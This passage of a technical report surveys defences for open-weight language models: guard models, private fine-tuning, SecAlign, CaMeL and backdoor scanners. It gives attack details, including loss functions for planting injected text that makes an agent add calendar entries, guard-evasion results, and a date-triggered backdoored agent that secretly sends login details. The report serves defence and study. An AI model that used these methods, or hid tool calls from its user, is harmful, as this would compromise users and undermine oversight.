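| Filtering out a subject | Helps, because there is less to extract | Should help for the same reason | Best record, but more training can restore the knowledge | No protection | Small overall, larger in related subjects |
| Training against the subject as well | – | – | About 20 times the tokens at one billion parameters | – | Small overall, larger in related subjects |
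| Unlearning with RMU | – | – | Fails quickly | – | Small overall, larger in related subjects |
| TAR | – | Partial; success rates from 26% to 83% on one model | Partial; fails when the attacker searches over settings | – | Large |
| SEAM | – | Little protection from abliteration | Little protection | – | Moderate |
| ART | – | Partial, against the edit it trains on | No protection | – | More refusals of harmless requests |
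| Adversarial training against GCG | Stops most GCG attacks, fails against adapted templates | – | – | – | – |
| Circuit breakers | Stop some simple attacks, fail against adapted ones | – | Fail, even on harmless text | Hold until someone fine-tunes the model | Small |

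## Adding protections where the model is hosted

A company that serves an open-weight model, or builds an agent on it, can control its use in ways that the developer gave up by releasing the weights. Customers reach the model only through the company's servers, so the company decides what they can send, what they get back and what the model may do. These controls don't affect anyone who downloads the model and runs it privately. The public weights also help people attack the company's service, because they can develop an attack on an identical copy for as long as they like and send only the finished version.

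### Controlling access

Rehearsal makes several of the usual measures less useful than they are for a closed model.

| Measure | What it stops | What an attacker with the public weights can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Refusing partly written answers | Prefilling through the service | Search at home for a message that makes the model begin by agreeing |
| Withholding token probabilities | Random search on the live service | Read the probabilities from the downloaded copy |
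| Limiting queries | Searches that need thousands of tries on the live service | Search at home and send one message |
| Logging and banning | Repeated attempts from accounts the company can link | Open a new account, or plant text that an innocent customer's assistant will read |
| Updating the model, prompt or filters | Many attacks tuned to the old version | Rehearse again, if the new model is also public |

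Refusing prefilled answers takes little effort and blocks an attack that worked on nearly every open model that Struppek and colleagues tested. The company also has to stop customers from getting the same effect by typing the special tokens that mark where a user's message ends and the model's answer begins. A method that *Fooling LLM Safety Guards into Judging the Wrong Text* (Kanwat, 2026) applies to guard models would also work here. The software converts the untrusted text into tokens separately and treats any typed markers as ordinary characters.

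Query limits, logs and bans matter most for the parts of a system that attackers can't download. In *STACK*, McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2025) attacked a model behind filters that they could only query. Their search for a way past the input filter ran for 1,024 rounds and tried candidates on 16 requests per round, or more than 16,000 queries. A company that looks for long runs of similar messages should notice such a search.

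### Screening with guard models

A guard model reads the customer's message, the model's answer or both, and blocks what it classifies as harmful. A guard that reads answers can catch a harmful one regardless of which attack led to it, but it also blocks some harmless ones. If one message in 1,000 is harmful, a guard that catches 90% of harmful messages and blocks 5% of harmless ones will block 900 harmful messages and 49,950 harmless ones out of every million.

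McKenzie and colleagues put guards on the input and output of Qwen3-14B and set them to refuse 15% of harmless requests, a rate they call impractically high for most uses. Their best guard was an ordinary Gemma 2 model with a few examples in its prompt. With this guard in place, an attack that rewords requests persuasively never succeeded on a set of clearly dangerous requests. They then developed a separate attack on each component and combined these into one message, which succeeded for 71% of the same requests. To do this, they needed to know which component had blocked a message. A company can make that harder to determine by returning the same refusal, after the same delay, whichever component blocked the message.

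Many guard models are themselves open-weight, so attackers can use their gradients. A guard usually gives its verdict in a word or two, which makes the target simpler than the opening of a chat model's answer. The loss can be as short as

L = −log p("safe" | request + added text)

and an attacker who wants to get past the guard and the chat model together can add up their losses.

Kanwat tested five public guards by adding text that leads the guard to judge a harmless passage instead of the request. Most of these tests did not use gradients. The last column of the table counts only harmful items the guard caught when there was no attack.

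| Guard model | Harmful items missed without an attack | Harmless items flagged | Caught items that got past under the best attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 0.6B | 10.7% | 27.8% | 93.4% |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 37.7% | 15.8% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard 20B | 43.5% | 12.0% | 100% |
| Shieldstral 3B | 50.0% | 6.7% | 99.2% |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 72.0% | 2.8% | 100% |

The guards that missed less also flagged more harmless text, although the harmless items include some that Kanwat chose because guards tend to flag them. The last column somewhat favors the attacker, since it shows the most successful of 52 kinds of attack for each guard, chosen after the results were known. One kind that Kanwat picked before the final tests still succeeded for 72% to 100% of the caught items. The study measured only whether the guard let the text through, and a chat model might still have refused the request.

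Kanwat also retrained Shieldstral to resist these attacks. The success rate of new variants fell from 75% to between 0.8% and 1.6%, with little change on ordinary text. But a search that used the guard's score, with at most 300 tries per item, got 47 of 50 items past the retrained guard. GCG succeeded on all 20 items tried. A company that retrains a guard should therefore keep the guard's weights and scores private.

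In 2026, Cisco tested gpt-oss-safeguard, OpenAI's open-weight model for classifying content, alongside the ordinary gpt-oss models.

| Model | Attack success with one message | Attack success in a conversation |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 7.2% | 61.2% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 14.2% | 79.6% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 12.3% | 78.6% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 17.6% | 91.8% |

The safeguard models did worse than ordinary models of the same size. However, Cisco used them as chatbots, which OpenAI advises against, so the results don't show how well safeguard models screen other models' messages. Kanwat's figures are better evidence on that. Cisco's results do show that a company shouldn't choose a safeguard model as its chatbot in the hope of making the product safer.

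The absolute rates are less certain than the ranking. For gpt-oss-20b, both rates are about twice what Chang and colleagues at Cisco found in 2025. A published model's weights don't change, so the difference must come from the tests. Cisco recommends filtering, rate limits and monitoring of whole conversations, but it tested the models without any of these.

### Keeping part of the system secret

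Attackers practise on the public model, so a company might change its own copy privately in the hope that their attacks will fail on it. The best evidence concerns private fine-tuning. Experiments in *One Leak Away* suggest that it helps against ordinary suffixes, as *Snare* also found, but much less against text designed to transfer.

The experiments used eight public chat models with 7 to 13 billion parameters and five fine-tuned versions of each, which the attacker could not query. Suffixes that GCG had found on the public model worked on the fine-tuned versions in 9% to 40% of cases. Probe-Guided Projection (PGP) raised this to between 63% and 89%. In PGP, the attacker first fine-tunes a few copies of the public model on other data and checks which jailbreaks still work on them. The attacker then trains a linear classifier to predict from the public model's hidden states whether a jailbreak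 will transfer, and searches for text that moves those states in the direction that predicts transfer.

| Base model | GCG on the public weights | GCG on the private weights | PGP on the public weights | PGP after a secret change to the weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 24.4% | 47.4% | 69.6% | 18.2% |
| Llama-3-8B | 12.4% | 34.8% | 75.8% | 28.0% |
| DeepSeek-7B | 17.2% | 43.8% | 89.0% | 31.2% |
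| Gemma-7B | 24.4% | 65.0% | 67.2% | 23.4% |

PGP with only the public weights beat GCG with the private weights on all four models. PGP also worked in 66% to 85% of cases on models fine-tuned with LoRA. Adding examples of refusals to the fine-tuning data reduced its success rate by 3 to 16 percentage points. A company also can't rely on hiding which public model it started from, because attacks built on the wrong base model often still worked more than 60% of the time.

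The last column of the table gives the results of a defence called PGP-Guard. Before fine-tuning, the company secretly rearranges and rescales some of the weights without changing any of the model's answers. The effect is surprisingly large. Until the company fine-tunes it, the altered model gives the same answers as the public one and is vulnerable to the same attacks, so the protection must arise because fine-tuning changes the two models differently. Merely reordering a network's units shouldn't cause that difference, so the rescaling presumably accounts for most of the protection. An attacker who knew about the defence could make many rearranged copies, fine-tune them and look for attack text that works on most of them. A company should try this attack on its own model before relying on PGP-Guard.

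There is less evidence on private prompts. An attacker who doesn't know the prompt can write many plausible ones and search for text that works with all of them, much as GCG finds one suffix for many requests. Kanwat tested a related case, in which the attacker didn't know the safety question that the company had given its guard. An attack that combined five wrong guesses at the question still got all 75 requests past the guard. A customer may also be able to get a chat model to repeat its prompt, because the model receives it with every message.

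A private guard seems to help more. When McKenzie and colleagues built their attack on a stand-in system and sent it to the real one without any trial queries, it succeeded for 33% of requests, compared with 71% when they could query the real system. The two attacks also used different methods, so secrecy may not explain the whole gap. A company that hides its guard also has to prevent attackers from querying it thousands of times, or they can learn enough to raise the success rate again.

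### Planting text for an agent to read

An agent that reads web pages or email gives attackers a way in that doesn't require an account. Suppose a company's assistant answers questions about web pages and can add entries to the user's calendar. A tester wants to know whether a passage on a page about geese can make it add the entry "Feed the geese", which the user never asked for. The tester downloads the public base model and writes down many guesses at the context *c*: the company's prompt, the user's question and the rest of the page. The loss for a planted passage *s* is

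L(s) = average over the guesses *c* of −log p(call that adds the entry | *c* with *s* on the page)

The tester searches for a passage with a low loss, as in any suffix attack. Averaging the loss over guesses at the real context makes the passage more likely to work there. The tester then puts the passage on a test page and asks the real assistant an ordinary question about that page.

Refusal training offers little protection here, because adding a calendar entry is an ordinary action and the only problem is who asked for it. Query limits and bans don't help much either, because the passage arrives with an innocent customer's request and is logged under the victim's account.

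### Training a model to ignore planted instructions

A company can train its model to treat outside text as material to work on and never as instructions. In SecAlign, the software puts trusted instructions and untrusted text into separately marked parts of the input. The training data contains documents with an added instruction, such as a recipe request whose text also asks about the origins of yoga. Each example comes with a wanted answer *y*₊ that does only the user's task and an unwanted answer *y*₋ that follows the added instruction. If π is the probability under the model in training and π₀ the probability under the original, the loss is

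L = −log σ(β log[π(y₊)/π₀(y₊)] − β log[π(y₋)/π₀(y₋)])

where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and β is a fixed weight. The two models are the same at the start, so the loss is −log 0.5, or 0.69. Suppose β is 1 and training raises the probability of the wanted answer from 0.2 to 0.4 and lowers that of the unwanted one from 0.2 to 0.05. The ratios are 2 and 1/4, σ gives 8/9, and the loss falls to 0.12.

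Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025) found in *Meta-SecAlign* that this training made larger models much worse as agents. SecAlign had mostly placed the added instructions at the end of the text, so the model learned to ignore whatever instruction came last, including the user's own. Meta-SecAlign places about half of them at the beginning. It also trains on the original model's own answers, whereas SecAlign used answers from an outdated model. Chen and colleagues, most of them at Meta, published the resulting weights for companies to use.

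| Llama-3.3-70B | No defence | SecAlign | Meta-SecAlign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary tasks completed (AgentDojo) | 59.8% | 6.2% | 84.5% |
| Injection succeeds (AgentDojo) | 14.7% | 0% | 1.9% |
| Injection succeeds (InjecAgent) | 53.8% | 0% | 0.5% |
| Injection with a GCG suffix succeeds (AlpacaFarm) | 98.1% | 53.8% | 47.1% |

SecAlign's 0% attack success rate on AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, banking and travel tasks, is little evidence that it resists attacks, because a model that completes only 6% of its own tasks can hardly carry out an attacker's. The rise in task completion to 84.5% with Meta-SecAlign is specific to this Llama model, which often failed to call its tools properly before the training. On three other models, the improved training lowered completion of the same tasks by at most about two percentage points.

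The last row matters most for a company that runs the published weights, because anyone can download them and run GCG. The attack still succeeded almost half the time, though the rate was lower (20.7%) on the 8-billion-parameter version. Nasr and colleagues later reached a 96% success rate against Meta-SecAlign with a search that used no gradients. Chen and colleagues write that prompt injection "is not solved", and the original *SecAlign* (2024) did not present its method as sufficient on its own either.

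The earlier version of SecAlign had seemed much stronger because GCG almost never succeeded against it. Pandya, Labunets and colleagues (2025), in *May I have your Attention?*, showed that this was due to a weakness in GCG's search. They compared GCG with a version that picked candidate tokens at random instead of by gradient. The two did about equally well over 50 examples, which showed that the gradient of the usual loss was giving the search almost no guidance.

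They therefore began with a different loss. When a transformer produces a token, each of its attention heads spreads a total weight of 1 over the earlier tokens. For one head, the new loss is

L = 1 − (weight on the planted instruction)

so a head that puts 0.3 of its weight there has a loss of 0.7. The full loss adds up the heads that most affect the target output. The search lowers this loss for 350 steps and then runs ordinary GCG for 150. The table gives the success rates against SecAlign for different numbers of added tokens.

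| Added tokens | Llama-3-8B: GCG | Llama-3-8B: new attack | Mistral-7B: GCG | Mistral-7B: new attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 12.5% | 20% | 32.5% | 75% |
| 25 | 32.5% | 57.5% | 57.5% | 77.5% |
| 30 | 35% | 60% | 60% | 80% |
| 35 | 45% | 72.5% | 70% | 82.5% |

Adding five tokens nearly tripled the new attack's success rate on Llama-3, and an attacker could fit thousands in a web page. StruQ, an older defence of the same kind, did worse. GCG and the new attack together broke it on 31 of 40 examples with Llama-3 and 38 of 40 with Mistral, using 20 tokens. *A Critical Evaluation of Defenses against Prompt Injection Attacks* (2025) also found both defences weaker than their designers had reported.

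Each rate in the table comes from only 40 examples, so chance could shift it by around 15 points. The attack only had to make the model print one fixed word, which is easier than making an agent call a tool with the right details. Pandya and colleagues also gave the attacker the whole prompt, which they say is often unrealistic. The experiment therefore shows that the trained model can't be trusted to resist attacks on its own, but it doesn't measure how often an outsider would succeed against a company that keeps its prompt private.

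### CAISI's tests of GLM-5.2

Some open-weight models now resist known injections well without special training by their host. In July 2026, CAISI ran Z.ai's GLM-5.2 as an agent in a simulated workspace with email, a calendar and documents. For each attacker's goal and each place to hide the text, CAISI used whichever of 31 public attacks had worked best on a separate set of examples. None of the selected attacks hijacked GLM-5.2.

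CAISI also used an automated system to search for new attacks on each model. GLM-5.2 withstood more rounds of this search than the other open-weight models but fewer than the closed American ones. The search covered only one goal and one hiding place, with five runs. It is still the more relevant result for a company facing determined attackers, because a model can resist known attacks and fail against a new one, as GPT-5 Mini did in the tests by Nasr and colleagues.

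GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 openly malicious questions about hacking, even when CAISI added the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. But it never refused during ten tasks that asked it to develop working exploits step by step without stating a malicious purpose. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often and in more detail than the American models did.

CAISI compared GLM-5.2, which it ran on its own servers with no added filters, with American models that had their providers' filters switched on. A company that hosts GLM-5.2 could narrow the gap by adding its own filters, but they would have to check what the agent is doing as well as how the customer words the request.

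### Limiting what the agent can do

A company can also design the agent so that planted text has little power even if it fools the model. CaMeL, a design from 2025, splits the work between two models, as Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, explain. One model sees only the user's request and a description of the tools, and writes a short program. The other reads the untrusted text but has no access to tools. If a user asks the assistant to put the date of Ann's goose show in the calendar, the program might be:

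1. Find Ann's latest email.
2. Have the second model extract the date from it.
3. Add a calendar entry for that date.

An attacker might hide an instruction in the email that tells the second model to forward the user's mail to a stranger. Even if that model is fully deceived, the program has no step that forwards mail, and the model that wrote the program never received the email. Attack text computed using the public weights works no better than a crude attempt, since neither can add a step to the program.

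The attacker can still make the second model return a wrong date. If the program contains a choice, such as replying only if the email is urgent, the hidden text may also determine the outcome. For such cases, CaMeL tracks where each piece of data came from and checks it against rules before each tool call. A rule might forbid sending private data to anyone not entitled to read it, but a rule about recipients won't catch a wrong date. The company has to write these rules itself.

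The guarantee can fail when several agents work together. Peters-Gill and colleagues set up three CaMeL agents, one to query a database, one to send notifications and one to coordinate them. They hid an instruction in a database of job applicants. The coordinator included a summary of the data in its message to the notification agent, which treated the whole message as a trusted request and emailed the applicants' details to an outside address. Their remedy, multi-CaMeL, gives each agent separate channels for instructions and data, and the software blocks any instruction that depends on what a tool returned.

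The tests covered five models on a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, with 949 injected tasks per model. Without CaMeL, the injections succeeded in 12.9% of cases on average, ranging from 0% for GPT-5.5 to 36.1% for GPT-4.1. With CaMeL on each agent, the average fell to 0.2%, and with multi-CaMeL no attack succeeded. The tests used the benchmark's ready-made injections, which are weaker than text computed for a particular model. Stronger injections would probably raise the 12.9% considerably, but they should affect the CaMeL results much less, because CaMeL's protection doesn't depend on how persuasive the text is.

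CaMeL's main drawback is that it makes ordinary tasks harder to complete. The first model has to plan how to use each tool's output before seeing it, so the company must describe the format of every tool's results in advance. A task such as "do what Ann's email asks" fits this design poorly, because the plan depends on text that the planning model isn't allowed to read. On a separate set of 112 industrial maintenance tasks, putting CaMeL on each agent lowered the share of tasks completed by 21.6 percentage points on average, and multi-CaMeL lowered it by another 3.2. For the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, the losses were 13.4 and 0.85 points. All five models tested were closed, and weaker models tended to lose more, so a company that plans to use CaMeL with an open-weight model should first measure the loss on its own tasks.

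## Checking a downloaded model for tampering

A company that hosts an open-weight model also has to trust the files it downloaded, which may come from a mirror site or a stranger's account. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes two dangers. The files may contain malicious code that runs when someone loads the model. Even if the code is harmless, the weights may contain a backdoor, so that the model behaves normally until a trigger appears.

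### How hidden behaviour gets into the weights

The simplest way for an attacker to get a tampered model to users is to republish it under the original model's name. *Can Open Be Too Open?* (Zingg, Tramèr and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a phishing site that looks like the real download page.

An attacker can also poison the training data by posting text on websites where developers are likely to collect data. The developer then unknowingly trains on the poisoned text and publishes a model with a backdoor. Zingg and colleagues cite research in which a few poisoned documents were enough to create a backdoor. A dishonest employee, or the developer itself, could add such documents deliberately. In all these cases the backdoor is in the original model, so an exact copy has it too.

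Some hidden behaviour appears only after the user quantizes the model, which means storing each weight with fewer bits. Many people do this to run a model on cheaper hardware. Suppose a user is going to round every weight to the nearest whole number. The attacker first trains a malicious model in which one weight is 2. Any value between 1.5 and 2.5 rounds to 2, so the attacker can then retrain the model to behave well while keeping that weight in this range. With the weight at 1.6, the model passes its tests. The user then rounds the weight to 2 and gets the malicious model back.

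*Exploiting LLM Quantization* (Egashira et al., 2024) showed that this works on real language models. One of its example models inserts brand names such as McDonald's into its answers, but only after the user has compressed it. The attack worked only on simple formats whose rounding doesn't depend on the particular model. *Mind the Gap* (2025) extended it to nine of the more complicated GGUF formats, which the popular programs llama.cpp and ollama use. Fine-tuning can also trigger hidden behavior, according to research by Gloaguen and colleagues that *You Are the Trigger* (2026) cites.

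### Source, signature and hash

The easiest checks are of the file's origin. A developer can sign a release with a private key, and anyone can use the matching public key to confirm that the holder of the private key signed exactly this file. An attacker who has stolen the private key can also produce a valid signature for a malicious file.

A hash is a short string that a program computes from every byte of a file, so changing a single weight changes the hash. The user computes the hash of the download and compares it with the one the developer published. The published hash has to come from somewhere the attacker can't edit, because whoever runs a fake download page can also post the fake file's hash there.

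Gaperon-8B would pass a hash check even though it has had a harmless backdoor since pretraining. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) explains that a nine-token Latin phrase makes the model switch from English to French. Suppose a company downloads Gaperon-8B from a mirror site where an attacker has edited a few thousand weights. The file's hash differs from the developers' hash, so the company deletes it and downloads the genuine model, whose hash matches. The Latin phrase still switches the model to French, because the developers computed their hash from weights that already contained the backdoor. If the backdoor had come from poisoned web pages, the developers might not have known about it when they signed the file.

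Compressed copies are harder to check. If a volunteer compresses a model and uploads the result, its hash won't match the original's even if nobody has tampered with it. A company can avoid this by compressing the verified original itself, but compression is also what activates the behaviour Egashira and colleagues planted.

### Loading the file safely

Some older model files use pickle, a Python format that can contain code that runs when the file is loaded. The safetensors format stores only the model's weights, which are numbers, and a description of how to arrange them, so loading a safetensors file can't run an attacker's code. But a model often comes with separate scripts, and Zingg and colleagues cite research that found malicious loading scripts on Hugging Face. A company should therefore not run bundled scripts that nobody has read. Microsoft recommends malware scanning as a first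 line of defence. None of these measures addresses a backdoor in the weights, because it is made of ordinary numbers that any format can store.

### Comparing the weights with a trusted copy

A company that wants the developer's exact release doesn't have to examine individual weights, because it can check that the file is the same by comparing its hash with the original's. A fine-tuned version will have a different hash even without tampering, so the company instead subtracts the original weights from the new ones and looks for rows that have changed far more than the rest.

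In *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs*, Mohammed Tanveer of Microsoft planted backdoors by editing weights directly and then tested ways to find them. Like training, the attack computes the gradient of a loss with respect to the weights. The loss is low when the model responds to a chosen trigger with a chosen output, and each step changes the row of weights with the largest gradient. The chosen output was either a short marker word or text formatted as a tool request, and the experiments never carried out the tool requests.

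Tanveer tried this on 18 models, although some runs were incomplete. In the first series, eight models produced the exact marker word. OLMo-2-7B and gpt-oss-20b also did so after larger changes, and Gemma-2-2B after a change of trigger. Only GPT-2, Mistral-7B and Qwen3-8B produced a complete tool request.

The edit to Phi-2, a model with 2.8 billion parameters, took under six minutes and changed roughly 5,600 weights, about 0.0002% of the total. On eight ordinary prompts, the edited model's most likely next token matched the original's at every position. But Phi-2 was the only one of six edited models to stay within Tanveer's limit for such changes. The edit to Phi-4-mini raised the model's perplexity, a measure of how poorly it predicts ordinary text, from 33 to nearly 10,900, damage that any user would notice.

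The change to Phi-2 was easy to see in the weights. Tanveer flagged any row whose change was more than three standard deviations above the average, and the largest change in Phi-2 was 226 standard deviations above it. But harmless fine-tuning also produces outliers. The table compares three altered versions of Llama-3.2-3B. The last column counts how many of 39 sampled outputs contained the planted phrase when the model wrote freely, without the trigger.

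| Version | Largest outlier, in standard deviations | Blocks of weights changed | Outputs with the planted phrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoor from edited weights | 20.4 | 3 | 0 of 39 |
| Backdoor from poisoned training examples | 14.6 | 196 | 31 of 39 |
| Harmless fine-tuning | 14.1 | 196 | Not reported |

The comparison flagged all three, and its results for the poisoned and the harmless fine-tuning were almost identical. It can therefore show that someone changed the weights, and where, but not why. Tanveer also tried to plant backdoors while keeping the outliers small. None of the nine completed runs produced the exact output, but that is too few runs to rule out a better method.

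### Why ordinary tests miss a backdoor

If a trigger appears in one of every million ordinary prompts, a test with 10,000 prompts has about a 1% chance of including it. The attacker can also choose a trigger that won't occur until after the tests. In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned an agent on pairs of conversations that differed only in the date and in one extra tool call. When the system date was in 2026, the agent did its normal work and also sent login details to an outsider. According to *Model-as-a-Trojan* (2026), the agent did this on at least 99.6% of triggered requests, it never mentioned it in its visible reply, and standard alignment benchmarks did not reveal it.

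General ability tests are not much better. In *ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026), the average scores of backdoored models stayed within about 2.5 percentage points of those of clean models with otherwise similar fine-tuning. Scores on TruthfulQA, which tests for common misconceptions, moved by up to 10 points, falling when the backdoor suppressed refusals and rising when it made the model negative about a subject. Such a change could be a warning sign, but someone who has downloaded a single model has no matching clean version to compare it with.

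Testing is more likely to succeed if it covers the conditions under which the company will use the model. For an agent, that means varying the system date (including future dates), the company's name and the available tools. The company should test the compressed version it will run, because tests of the full version may overstate or understate the risk. Simulated rounding to four bits stopped all three of Tanveer's working backdoors in that test from producing their exact output, whereas rounding activates the attack by Egashira and colleagues.

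Monitoring can catch tampering that testing misses. For example, a log of tool calls shows SilentCall's hidden request, which the user never sees. Designs such as CaMeL, which protect an agent from planted text, help less against backdoors, because a backdoored planning model could write the harmful step into the program itself. Rules that separate software enforces before each tool call would still apply.

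### Scanning for an unknown trigger

A scanner tries to find the trigger without being told what it is. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, built one at Microsoft around the observation that backdoored models tend to memorise the examples that poisoned them. The scanner gives the model only the tokens that normally come before a user's message and lets it continue, with 510 different sampling settings. It then collects strings that recur in the outputs and scores each string *x* with a loss that in simplified form is

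L(x) = average over test prompts of [γ · (attention from the prompt to *x*) + δ · (entropy of the answer) + ζ · (log probability of the usual answer)]

where γ, δ and ζ are fixed weights. A low loss is suspicious. It means that the model processes the string almost separately from the prompt, that its answer has become predictable, and that this answer differs from the usual one. Entropy measures how unpredictable the next token is. Four equally likely tokens give an entropy of 1.39, but if one has a probability of 0.97 and the others 0.01 each, the entropy is 0.17. Finally, the scanner puts the ten best candidates in front of ordinary prompts and checks whether the answers change.

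On models trained to repeat a fixed phrase after a trigger, the scanner found 36 of 41 backdoors and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. In the five failures, the trigger either did not stand out among the leaked strings or ranked outside the top ten. The scanner also found five of six backdoors that made a model write insecure code. For that test, however, the last step counted security flaws, so the researchers had to know what kind of harm to look for.

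The scanner benefits from imprecise triggers. In the smallest model, a single token from the five-token trigger activated the backdoor about half the time. Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could train the model to respond only to the full trigger. They also worked mainly with fixed phrases, and other work suggests that scanners do much worse without one:

- *Localize-and-Detect* (2026) reports a test of a trigger-reconstruction scanner on 18 models that had learned biased behaviour with no explicit trigger. The scanner flagged none of them, although fragments of the biased content appeared in the text it drew from all 18. It also extracted nothing from two models with a fully working trigger, whose training had counted the loss only on the answers. Such training gives a model no reason to learn to write the trigger.
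- *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a model whose trigger was an obsessive interest in a fictional franchise. Only one of 512 freely sampled outputs had anything to do with it, and that one would not have activated the backdoor.
- In Tanveer's comparison of the three Llama versions, free sampling never produced the phrase planted by editing weights. That model had no poisoned training examples to memorise.

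Hughes and colleagues tested other search methods on about 800 backdoored models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. They assumed the defender knows which behaviour to worry about but has no clean copy of the model. GCG and two other gradient searches never found a planted trigger. They found ordinary jailbreaks instead, as one would expect from a loss that rewards any agreeable opening to a response.

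Trying tokens directly worked better. Hughes and colleagues tried about 24,000 random tokens plus the real trigger, which had the highest success rate in 14 of 28 set-ups. This result overstates what a defender could do, because the trigger was always among the candidates and the researchers tried it in the right position. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are ten billion possible two-token triggers. Some models were also so easy to jailbreak that the trigger didn't stand out, and on one of them it ranked 345th.

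Tanveer's scanner tries rare and special tokens as triggers and looks for output that resembles a command, such as a request to start a program. It returns one of three verdicts.

| Models | Backdoored | Suspicious | Clean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 with a backdoor | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| 17 without one | 0 | 17 | 0 |

The scanner rated every model at least suspicious, so a suspicious rating doesn't help a user decide anything. Its backdoored ratings were always right, but Tanveer had refined its rules on these same models, some of which were related versions of one another, so it could easily do worse on new models. It is unclear why the scanner missed the fifth backdoor, which involved a GGUF version of a model. The scanner also rates a model as backdoored only if it finds a command, so a model with a backdoor that only changes its opinions would be rated suspicious at most.

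If a scanner finds a backdoor, discarding the model is safer than repairing it. Microsoft notes that several kinds of safety training failed to remove backdoors in Anthropic's experiments. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied harmless triggers that make a model switch languages, and found that some internal features identified triggered prompts almost perfectly but did not control the switch. Removing those features might leave the backdoor working.

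### A proof that some backdoors can't be found

Better scanners may not solve the problem. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim et al., 2022) proves that some backdoors are infeasible to detect, even for someone who has the weights and the training data. In the paper's example, a bank hires an outside firm to train a classifier for loan applications, and the firm can later sell customers a service that changes a few digits of an application so that the classifier approves it.

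In the construction that hides the backdoor from someone with the weights, the firm runs the agreed training program on the agreed data. It tampers only with the random numbers that the program starts from, replacing them with numbers that look random but have a secret pattern. Anyone who knows the secret can make a small change to an input that reverses the classifier's decision. Telling the two kinds of numbers apart would require solving a problem that cryptographers believe no efficient program can solve. In one version, the problem involves lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. In another, it is finding a hidden group of fully connected points in a large random network.

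The proof therefore depends on these problems being hard. It also covers only two simple kinds of model, those built on random Fourier features and networks with a single hidden layer. Goldwasser and colleagues have a second construction that uses digital signatures and can put a backdoor in any classifier, but that backdoor is guaranteed to stay hidden only from people who can't see inside the model. Neither result shows that a particular language model has an undetectable backdoor. But if the assumptions hold, the proof rules out a scanner that works on every possible model.

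Defenders may be able to neutralise a backdoor without finding it. If the bank supplies the random numbers and can verify the training, the firm has nothing to tamper with. The bank can also add noise to each input to mask the small change that triggers the backdoor, but this works only if it knows roughly how large that change will be.

*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) shows that the result does not carry over to backdoors that enter a model only through the labels of its training examples. Training that installs such a backdoor is a way of learning which inputs are triggers, so a defender with as many labelled examples as the attacker used can run the same training and learn the same rule. The attacker therefore cannot install a rule that is too hard for the defender to learn this way. Experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters agreed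 with this.

This result is less reassuring for someone who has just downloaded a model, because they have no labelled examples of the trigger. Kaneko assumes that the defender has them, for instance from investigating a past attack. The result also excludes edits made directly to the weights.

### Do many eyes make a model trustworthy?

People who favour open models often argue that these models deserve more trust because anyone can inspect them. Programmers make the same argument for open-source software. They call it the many-eyes principle, meaning that someone will spot every bug if there are enough independent reviewers. In 2024, an attacker who had spent about two years gaining the trust of volunteers put a backdoor into xz-utils, a widely used compression program. An engineer found it by investigating unusually slow logins, and others could then read the code and confirm what it did.

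The argument is strongest for models such as Ai2's OLMo, whose developers publish the training data and code as well as the weights. Reviewers can read the loading scripts, check whether the training code selects or orders the data in a suspicious way, and search the data for benchmark questions that would inflate the model's scores. Many backdoor scanners, including Microsoft's, need access to the weights. Users who run the weights themselves also know that the developer can't quietly switch them to a different model.

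Zingg and colleagues accept that it helps to have many people inspect the code, but argue that the same is not true of the model. A reviewer can often rebuild a program from its published code and check that the result matches the distributed version bit for bit. But training a large model twice on the same data normally gives different weights. One reason is that computers round numbers as they add them, and parallel hardware doesn't always add them in the same order. If a machine keeps three significant digits, (1.00 + 0.004) + 0.004 comes to 1.00, but 1.00 + (0.004 + 0.004) comes to 1.01. Few organisations could afford to retrain a leading model anyway. Outsiders therefore can't confirm that the published data and code produced the published weights.

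Someone who downloads a model would struggle to find a backdoor in it. The training data is too large to inspect thoroughly, and nobody can read a model's behaviour from its weights the way a programmer reads code. Some developers publish only a list of web addresses for their data, and the pages at those addresses may have changed since training.

Finding a fault in a model also helps less than finding one in software, where a patch often changes only a few lines. Fine-tuning or unlearning may only hide the fault, so the only sure remedy is to retrain the model from scratch. Some users will have fine-tuned their copy so much that they can't easily switch to a corrected version.

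New techniques may weaken the first objection. In attested training, the training program runs inside protected hardware that signs a record of the code, the data and the resulting weights. Users then have to trust the hardware's manufacturer instead of the developer's account of the training. So far, researchers have demonstrated attested training only for small models and for fine-tuning. It also wouldn't reveal that data had been poisoned, because the record would correctly show that the model had trained on that data.

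These are good reasons to expect less assurance from an open model than from well-reviewed software, but they don't justify trusting closed models more. Customers of closed models can only test inputs and outputs, and have to rely on the provider for everything else. Zingg and colleagues also cite a study that found no significant difference between open and closed software in the number or severity of vulnerabilities, so review by many people may achieve less than its supporters claim, even when the code is readable.

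## Estimating the worst case and deciding on release

A developer tests one version of an open-weight model before release, but other people then make many modified versions. They remove its refusals, train it on new data, and connect it to search engines and hacking tools. The original version's refusal rate is therefore a poor basis for deciding whether to release the model. The developer should instead estimate the capabilities of the most harmful version that someone could realistically make.

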